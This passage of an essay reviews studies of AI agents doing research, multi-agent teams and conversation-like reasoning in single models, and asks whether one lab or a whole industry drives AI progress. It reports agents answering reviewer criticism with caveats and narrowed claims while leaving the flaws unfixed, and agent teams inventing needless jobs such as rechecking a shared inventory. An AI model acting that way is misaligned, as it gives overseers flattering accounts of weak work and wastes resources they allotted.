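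Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, separate credits for experiments and full internet access. It could also start subagents and send drafts to AI reviewers. One of each original paper's authors then graded the result as a conference submission. One result scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering, except that the researchers had to fix one bug in the software around the model. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

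The agents failed at deciding what to do when those ideas didn't work. The agent studying personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested a few possible signals from a model's internal workings, found none that helped, and argued that no such signal existed. One of the original authors called this inference "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

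A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had most of the same problems on the question about tables but managed its budget differently, running out of money in just over two days with almost 100 hours left.

These results are fairly strong evidence against the narrowest single-agent view, that one program could have driven AI research by itself in mid-2026. They do not help decide whether one laboratory or a whole industry drives progress, because the agents lacked the judgement of a few experienced researchers, and every leading laboratory employs such people.

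There is also reason for caution about the results, because the study covers only two questions, and the graders had already answered those questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They also say that AI progress may not depend on this kind of open-ended work, since a laboratory could make a great deal of progress by having agents improve things that a computer can score, such as the speed of a training run.

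The failure may also be temporary. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise bad research, developers could use their verdicts to train agents to do better. But the experiment can't show whether the reviewers were reliable, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

### Do teams of agents beat one agent?

If one agent lacks judgement, a laboratory might try using a team of agents that check and correct each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations of model, task and agent setup. Single agents and teams had the same tools and instructions and similar amounts of computing, so a team could not win just by doing more work.

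In some teams the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers. In others they debated as equals, reported to a coordinating agent, or did both. The last two columns of the table give the change from a single agent's success rate, as a percentage of that rate.

| Task | One agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
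| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Using a team changed performance by −0.3% on average, but the effect varied greatly between tasks. Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third studies its operations. Making an object in Minecraft requires looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the object, in that order. Teams working on this task invented extra jobs, such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see, and used up their computing on messages.

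Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. This is only a tendency, since one kind of team still helped on the office tasks. Their statistical model explains little more than a third of the variation in results not used to fit it, though it correctly predicted the best form of organisation in 87% of those cases.

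A later study, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), looked at larger teams of agents building applications. The amount of text each agent processed fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose. Doubling a team from 8 agents to 16 would therefore more than double the total text processed. This resembles the experiment Trammell proposed to find the limit on parallel work, but he wanted to measure how much work larger groups complete in a fixed time, not how much text they process.

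These experiments are good evidence that adding interacting agents does not generally make a system more intelligent, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an industry outperforms a single laboratory. Each laboratory brings its own money, chips and ideas, while most of the teams in these experiments divided a fixed budget among a few agents. The results matter more for a company with a million copies of one model, which could not assume that the copies would work well together. AI research probably includes both parallel and sequential tasks, since researchers can test many ideas at once but often need one result before they know what to test next.

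### Is a debate inside one model a society?

The most direct experimental support for a social view of intelligence comes from the reasoning of single models. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) collected the reasoning that models wrote out before answering 8,262 problems. They had another AI model look through it for signs of conversation, such as questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint, and disagreements.

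Reasoning models showed these signs far more often than similar models without reasoning training. After adjusting for text length, the share of responses containing self-posed questions and answers was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3. On difficult chemistry problems, for example, one apparent voice would suggest a reaction and another would object.

To test whether this conversation helped, the researchers found a pattern of activity inside a small version of R1 that goes with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model was reasoning. The model's success rate at Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they suppressed the pattern, the success rate fell to 23.8%.

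They also trained a small model on Countdown, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. Its output began to include self-questioning and changes of viewpoint. Models first trained on dialogues learned faster than models first trained on monologues. After 40 steps of training with rewards, one model's accuracy was 38% if it had started with dialogues and 28% if it had started with monologues.

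The doubling of accuracy came from strengthening one carefully chosen pattern. Strengthening a random conversational pattern improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random unrelated one. The chosen pattern also made the model check its answers more often, which is very useful in Countdown. In the researchers' statistical analysis, checking and similar habits accounted for only about a fifth of the benefit. Even so, "Oh!" may help because it marks the moment when a model notices a mistake, whether or not anyone else seems to be speaking.

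*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay that shares two authors with this study, presents conversation as the cause of reasoning models' advantage on hard problems. That claim is stronger than the experiments support, because the researchers manipulated conversation only in small models playing simple games and have only correlations for the large models.

Whatever the explanation, a debate inside one model takes place within a single system, with one set of weights running on one company's chips. Kim, Gu and colleagues would classify the model's self-questioning as the work of a single agent. Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether the model contains a simulated group or a single mind that imagines one, but the answer would make no difference to who drives progress. If one model can provide the benefits of debate, a laboratory has less need of outside critics. The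 finding therefore slightly favours the single-agent view, even though the researchers who reported it see it as evidence for a social one.

### Limits that last as long as people do

Several of these findings suggest that people limit what AI agents can achieve. Kirgis and colleagues observe that many forecasts of self-improvement assume researchers will hand whole projects to agents and judge the results. Agents can increase the number of projects much faster than a laboratory can find people to judge them.

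Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, each of whom can properly assess two finished projects a week. It can use at most 200 projects a week, however many AI agents it runs. If AI reviewers can assess nine in ten projects without help, the limit rises to 2,000. If they can assess 99 in 100, it rises to 20,000, and if they can assess every project, this limit disappears.

Anthropic's figures are at least consistent with such a limit. The amount of code its engineers merge rose eightfold, twice the productivity gain its staff reported, though neither figure measures the time people spent on review.

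While people do the judging, a laboratory has to hire experienced researchers, whose judgment its AI systems cannot copy. These researchers usually come from universities or rivals, and they bring ideas with them and later take others away. This supports the whole-system view and helps to explain why leads have been short. But it shows a need for people, not a general need for many interacting systems. If AI took over the judging, the laboratory would still need chips, experiments and money from outside, but its discoveries would lose one of their main routes to other companies.

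This would help only if AI judged well. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, the most lenient AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the experts rejected, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. A laboratory that replaced its researchers with such a reviewer could approve thousands more projects each week but learn very little from them.
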